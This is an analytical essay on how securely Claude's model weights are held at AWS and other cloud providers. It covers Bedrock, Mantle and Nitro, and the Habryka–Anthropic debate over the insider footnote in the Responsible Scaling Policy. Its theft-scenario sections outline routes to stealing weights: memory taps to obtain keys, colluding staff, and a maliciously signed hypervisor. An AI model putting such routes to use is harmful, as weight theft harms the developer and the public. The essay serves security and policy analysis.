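AWS, rather than Anthropic, runs Claude on Amazon's servers when AWS customers use it through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies. More than 100,000 customers use Claude there, and Amazon (2026) lists recent versions, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, among the models it added in the third quarter of the year.

According to AWS's documentation, Bedrock keeps models in "model deployment accounts". There is one for each model provider in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the providers have no access to them. AWS copies each provider's model and software into its account. This protects Bedrock's customers, since Anthropic cannot read their prompts.

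Bedrock changes who counts as an insider with respect to the weights. On Rainier, Anthropic rents the instance, and AWS claims that nobody at AWS can get inside it. On Bedrock, AWS is in effect its own customer. Nitro may still keep the people who run the hosts out of the instance, but the Bedrock team is responsible for the account that contains it. The ordinary no-operator-access claim does not cover access by the renter's own staff, who on Bedrock work for AWS.

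AWS has tried to close this gap with Mantle, a newer engine for running models on Bedrock. AWS says that Mantle has no login tools, including the remote command lines and consoles that administrators normally use, and that all updates must carry a valid signature. Mantle also uses instance attestation for the parts that handle model weights. AWS is therefore restricting its own Bedrock engineers with the same method it offers to customers who want to lock out their own administrators.

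If Mantle works as AWS describes, a Bedrock engineer acting alone should not be able to copy Claude. Mantle does not protect against Amazon as a company, and Amazon also decides which hashes to accept on Bedrock. AWS does not seem to have described any way for Anthropic to check those hashes itself, although it might allow this privately. Mantle also protects only the models that AWS serves through it, so a model still running on an older Bedrock engine depends on that engine's controls.

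Amazon says most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium, and Trainium3 is already in production. But AWS's July 2026 list of instances that support attestation left out Trainium3. The list might be incomplete, or AWS might keep Mantle's weight-handling software on other machines. If neither is true, Mantle would lack one of its main safeguards on Trainium3.

Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product that the companies announced in April 2026, gives AWS customers access to Anthropic's own service through their existing AWS accounts. Anthropic presumably keeps control of the weights, so the arrangement should be closer to Rainier's than to Bedrock's.

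### Copies on other companies' hardware

Nitro does not protect the many copies of Claude on servers outside AWS. Anthropic says Claude is available on the three largest cloud platforms, which are Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also lists SpaceX and other providers among the companies that supply Anthropic's computing.

Sean reports that, besides the $110.0 billion it owes Amazon, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Amazon's share of the combined total is about 40%, even though Anthropic called AWS its primary training and cloud provider in April. Payments are a poor measure of where the weights are, because even a small deployment needs a complete copy.

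Each provider has its own staff, buildings and software. Even if Nitro made theft from AWS impossible, an attacker could target another company that holds the same model. Better security at AWS still reduces the number of places where a theft could happen, and some models may be at only one provider. Anthropic has not published which versions of Claude each provider holds. The security of an unreleased model still in training on Rainier might depend on AWS alone.

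Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers. At those sites, it would no longer have to trust a cloud provider's employees, but it would have to guard the buildings and vet the technicians itself, which AWS has practiced for many more years.

### Trainium outside Amazon's buildings

Customers have so far been able to use Trainium chips only through Amazon. TechSpot reports that Amazon plans to ship Trainium to customers' own data centers from late 2027, at first as complete systems, and that its engineers are testing the chips in data centers that AWS did not build and with different networking equipment. According to Xie and colleagues, Jassy confirmed on an October 2026 earnings call that outside sales of Trainium3 would begin in 2027. None of these systems had shipped as of December 2026.

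Amazon does not seem to have said whether the systems will include Nitro Cards and the Nitro hypervisor. It has put Nitro hardware in customers' buildings before, through its AWS Outposts service, so it could do so again. But AWS also relies on its release process, its monitoring and its control of the building to keep operators out, and here the buyer would control the building.

Sales of Trainium systems will not weaken AWS's claim about Rainier, but they will make "runs on Trainium" a less useful description. The phrase now implies that a model is on an AWS host, with whatever protection Nitro provides. After 2027, another company could buy Trainium systems and rent them to Anthropic, and that company's administrators might have full access to the machines. Anthropic could also buy systems for its own data centers, and Amazon would then be a supplier with no routine access to the weights.

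Sales would also let outsiders examine hardware that no laboratory can buy today. TechSpot cites an estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, so the chips for a 64-chip system would cost at least about $1.3 million. Most university groups could not afford that, though a buyer could let researchers test a spare machine. An intelligence agency could buy a system and practice on it before approaching a technician at one of Amazon's sites.

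## Arguments about the adversary: the cloud provider's own people

Amazon owns Rainier's servers and writes the software that keeps its employees out of them. In November 2025, people argued publicly about whether Anthropic has to protect its weights from Amazon itself. The debate was mostly about the wording of Anthropic's security policy, and hardly anyone mentioned Nitro. That was an unfortunate omission, because Nitro makes it much harder for one dishonest employee to steal the weights but does almost nothing to stop the company itself.

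### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, started the argument there with a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out the safety and security measures for its models. Habryka had sent the company a similar text a month or two earlier. His argument has five steps:

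1. In the RSP, Anthropic promises strong protection against several kinds of weight thief, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka takes this to include teams at the companies that host the weights.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host them. Habryka inferred from the many regions where Claude is available that copies are in ordinary data centers, without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds.
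3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds Claude. The team might alter the entry logs, or redirect a new instance to a different machine. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own that would reveal this.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty. He cited a paper by Anthropic on the hardware protections that would make this much harder, and said most of them were not yet standard in data centers.
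5. Anthropic is therefore probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka was concerned about whether the RSP meant anything. Under the version then in force, Anthropic had said it would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the required standard. He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he was unsure whether better security there would be good for the world.

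The second step is hard to dispute, since AWS itself runs Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's staff disputed the first, and later also the fourth.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

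Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 change to the RSP, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern. Clinton also commented off the record. The two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere even if those protections don't have to stop a cloud provider's executives.

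Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the May change put the threat out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. He counted people at other companies with authorized access as "insiders", and cited a US government definition that he thought supported this. He argued that such people are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that a company already has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small.

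Karnofsky also thought the standard was mainly for guarding against terrorists acting alone or in small groups, who worried him most at the level of capability that ASL-3 addresses. A theft by Amazon would not add much to that risk.

### The footnote on insiders

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month that Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections. It commits Anthropic to protecting against corporate espionage teams, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, "internal employees" and government programs that do not target Anthropic specifically. A footnote to "internal employees" excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision.

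The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". The definition depends only on access, so an employee's skill doesn't affect whether they count as sophisticated.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the same document. The weapons-related danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft, so a few employees being able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. With automated AI research, Anthropic was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not usually require theft.

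Habryka's reading of "insider" fits the wording better. The footnote refers to "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation also refers to employees. A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how it will meet the standard in a partner's environment, and it would be odd for that requirement to ignore the partner's staff. But Karnofsky's reading better fits the purpose of keeping the weights from terrorists who want help with a weapon, since Amazon is not such a group.

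Anthropic could also have made a seemingly stronger argument than the one about insiders. The policy also excludes about ten non-state organizations that have the resources of a state and can develop attacks from previously unknown flaws. Habryka anticipated this argument and objected that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly be limited to ten, and that this theft would not need such flaws. But the exclusion depends on an organization's capabilities, regardless of the method it uses. Amazon could plausibly be among even so few organizations, though Anthropic has not said which ones it means.

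Karnofsky later said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorized access to the weights, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead. His reading excludes far fewer people. It would bring AWS technicians back into scope, because they can touch the servers but have no permission to open the weights. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he said this was not his call and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

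Habryka thought that was unlikely to be true. He was also uneasy that the broad definition would exclude an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people by his count, when he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access. Another participant noted that criminals commonly get in by hacking an insider, so excluding many insiders also weakens the promise about criminals.

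### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the disputed text in version 3.0 of its RSP, a complete rewrite released on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original RSP committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

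Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) no longer lists the attackers that the company promises to withstand, and no longer includes the footnote on insiders. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but says it cannot make guarantees because attackers adapt. It also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. At the most advanced level, it recommends protection even against the insiders with the most access, including a developer's chief executive.

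One of these recommendations is that companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime do not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Anthropic presumably wrote this with rival AI developers in mind, but Amazon trains its own models too. Under such a regime, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it no longer had to defend its weights against Amazon as a company.

Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point about insiders. The rewrite removed the ambiguous words but left unclear whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. The same ambiguity reappeared in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says in the report that its protections are meant to stop corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. An Amazon executive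 who ordered a theft could fall into either category.

The commentary also reports that Anthropic admits no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or governments that exploit newly discovered flaws, and that it expects theft to become harder to prevent as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is unevenly developed.

In October, Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security to its public roadmap of safety goals, with a target of July 2027, explaining that these matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more bare-metal machines. The addition is sensible, but we can learn little from it about Amazon's buildings. The roadmap also describes an experiment with extremely secure working environments, in which Anthropic concentrated on lost productivity and left equally strong physical security for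 later.

### Nitro in the discussion

Neither Habryka's post nor the public replies from Clinton and Karnofsky mention Nitro. Only one commenter brought it up, arguing that no AWS employee has a mechanism for reading customer data, that being near a server is different from having access to it, and that NCC Group had confirmed AWS's claims.

The commenter had a good point about remote access. Habryka had written that data center executives could probably log in to the machines that process the weights, but a Nitro host should give them no way to log in. An executive acting personally would have no more technical access than anyone else at Amazon, and probably less than an engineer.

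Habryka answered that people have a long history of extracting secrets from hardware they can physically tamper with. He thinks a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could get the weights unencrypted. NCC Group's review does not contradict him, since it did not cover physical security. But his estimate goes beyond what any published physical attack has demonstrated, and none of those attacks targeted a Nitro host.

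Habryka may also have imagined a harder method of theft than necessary. A company that writes and signs a server's software does not need to attach anything to the server's memory to steal the weights.

### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND's 2024 study of model weights defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
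| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organizations, such as those of major states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

On RAND's scale, a single dishonest AWS operator belongs at SL3. A technician working with an engineer would also be at SL3, or at SL4 if a foreign intelligence service had recruited them. Amazon as a company does not fit the scale well. It has the money and skill of the attackers at the top, but it already runs the machine, while RAND's attackers mostly have to find a way in.

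Anthropic says in its current RSP that its industry-wide recommendations for the most dangerous capabilities would probably require security around SL4. A developer could reach that level against foreign governments and still depend on its cloud provider's honesty.

### One operator acting alone

An AWS operator trying to steal Claude's weights without help cannot log in to the host, and none of the permitted commands should return the contents of its memory. The operator would need a flaw in Nitro that AWS's engineers, its internal attack team and NCC Group's consultants had all missed, and would have to find and exploit it through an interface that logs every request.

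AWS's contract with Anthropic does little to deter an AWS insider, who is not a party to it. Criminal law is a stronger deterrent, since stealing trade secrets is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Amazon's commercial interest also helps, because the company would want to catch the thief as much as Anthropic would.

Habryka's argument is weakest when the adversary is a lone operator working remotely, because his fourth step assumes unlimited physical access, which such an operator doesn't have. In that case, the public evidence gives no good reason to think that Anthropic is breaking its promise.

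### A technician and an engineer

Two insiders working together might be able to steal model weights that neither could steal alone. The memory attacks of 2025 suggest that a technician who tapped a server would be more likely to get an encryption key than the weights themselves. The technician would then need the encrypted files. An engineer who works on AWS's storage servers might be able to copy those files but could not read them without the key.

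This would work only if the customer's own software used the key in the host's memory and no other encryption protected the files. AWS's encryption of a network volume would probably defeat the pair, because its key stays on the Nitro Card. They would also have to get the server back into service with the tap in place and Anthropic's software running on it. That would take luck or a third accomplice on most of AWS, but it might not on Rainier, where Anthropic is the only user Amazon has named.

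The engineer could instead supply a part from one of AWS's debugging machines for the technician to install in a production host. Redford and Kuan report that Nitro has checks against this, but they assessed only the design. Or the engineer might be someone who writes Nitro's software and tries to add a malicious change. A technician would be little help with that, and even if one reviewer were helping, the change would still have to get past an experienced engineer from outside the team.

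AWS records the engineer's commands, but the technician's part might leave no useful record unless a second person must be present when someone opens a server.

Amazon is still on Anthropic's side here, which makes the case very different from the one Habryka described. The two conspirators have to hide from both Amazon and Anthropic, and either conspirator might confess or make a mistake. A theft like this seems possible but difficult, and no public test shows how difficult. Anthropic's assurances also matter most in this case. Karnofsky counted technicians without authorized access among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop, and outsiders have only his impression that Anthropic can stop them.

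### Amazon signs different software

If Amazon's leadership wanted the weights, it could sign a version of the Nitro hypervisor that copies customers' memory and install it on a few of Anthropic's hosts. Neither the host's signature check nor attestation would stop this. Amazon also keeps the logs and runs the network, so Anthropic would probably see nothing unusual.

Nitro offers no technical protection against this, and AWS does not claim that it does. The main practical obstacle is the number of people who would have to know. AWS's release process involves authors, reviewers, security staff and the team that runs the signing pipeline. Executives could order exceptions, but the people who carried them out would know about them. Habryka's physical operation might need fewer people, but it would also be less certain to work.

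So the question is whether Amazon would want to steal the weights. Habryka estimated an about 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has an espionage team capable of such a theft, and a roughly 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. That year ended in November 2026, and no attempt seems to have come to light, though a successful one might well have stayed secret.

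Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that the idea was absurd. He argued that if a company like Microsoft were caught, it would lose far more than it could gain and its executives would go to prison. He put the chance that it had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. Habryka replied that executives under pressure sometimes commit crimes, and gave the example of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for what he thought was a smaller gain.

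He also described a situation in which the theft would pay. Imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude would raise its chance of having one by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3% of the company's value

If *L* is the share of its value that the company would lose if caught, the expected loss is 0.10 × *L*. The theft breaks even when *L* is 30%. If *L* is lower, a purely selfish company would gain from the theft.

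The result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 30%, which seems more realistic for a plot involving dozens of engineers, the theft is no longer profitable once exposure would cost 10% of the company's value. Amazon also has less to gain than the hypothetical Microsoft in Habryka's example, because it already profits from Claude by selling it through Bedrock and owning part of Anthropic. Stealing the weights would let Amazon study them and train its own models on them, but it could not openly sell the result as Claude.

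Amazon would also have more to lose than most companies. AWS earns a large part of Amazon's profit by storing other companies' confidential data, and many of those companies compete with Amazon in retail, video or software. If Amazon were found to have secretly rewritten Nitro to steal its largest AI customer's model weights, all of them would have reason to wonder whether Amazon would steal from them too.

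Hodak is therefore probably right that Amazon would not do this today. But Habryka is right that commercial interest is a weaker kind of protection than the RSP seemed to promise. That protection depends on how valuable the models become, and both Habryka and Karnofsky expected the temptation to grow as the models became more capable.

### What a breach would cost

AWS would breach its service terms if Amazon built a way to read customers' content on a Nitro instance. A court can enforce those terms, which makes them better for customers than a statement in a white paper. But AWS can revise its standard terms by posting a new version, and a customer would have to discover a breach before it could sue.

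The standard agreement caps Amazon's liability at about a year's payments. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years, so in an average year the cap could be around $10 billion, which would still be a serious sum for Amazon. However, the agreement excludes liability for the value of a customer's content, which is most of the loss when a model is stolen. A court might refuse to apply these limits to deliberate theft.

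Amazon would have larger worries than the contract. Under federal trade secret law, a court can fine an organization up to three times the value of what it stole, including the research costs it avoided. Anthropic could sue separately for its losses. Amazon would also risk the $13 billion it had invested in Anthropic by April 2026 and whatever remained of Anthropic's promised spending on AWS. For comparison, the emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

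These penalties are a much weaker deterrent if the company's executives believe that nobody outside could detect the theft, and an outsider would have great difficulty detecting it on Nitro.

### Court and government orders

Amazon might also change Nitro because a government told it to. AWS promises to challenge overly broad orders for customers' content. Judging by its service terms, it could answer an order for data in a customer's memory by simply saying that it has no means of reading that data.

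Critics of American cloud providers, many of them in Europe, do not find this reassuring. They point out that an American company has to obey American orders wherever its servers are. That point hardly matters for Rainier, whose known sites are all in the United States. The more relevant criticism is that AWS lacks access only because it designed Nitro that way, and a government could order it to change the design. NCC Group declined to give any assurance about later changes, including compelled ones.

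American law is unsettled on whether a court can make a company weaken its own product. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write special software so that the FBI could guess the passcode on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple's position was much like Amazon's with Nitro, because only Apple could sign software that the phone would accept. Apple refused, arguing that the All Writs Act of 1789 did not give courts this power. Meanwhile, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request about a different phone. The FBI then found another way into the attacker's phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

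AWS could make the same arguments, and it could add that a hostile version of Nitro would endanger many more people than unlocking one phone. It might win, but an order under surveillance law could be secret, and then the public would not learn the outcome. Companies have also faced pressure over their security designs from other countries. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users in February 2025, after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

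The American government has no obvious reason to go through Amazon to get Claude's weights, since it could send an order to Anthropic, which has the weights and knows how to use them. An order to Amazon would make sense mainly if the government wanted to keep Anthropic from finding out, or if Anthropic was already fighting an order in court. In either case, Amazon's commercial interest would no longer protect the weights very well, because Amazon would face legal penalties for refusing.
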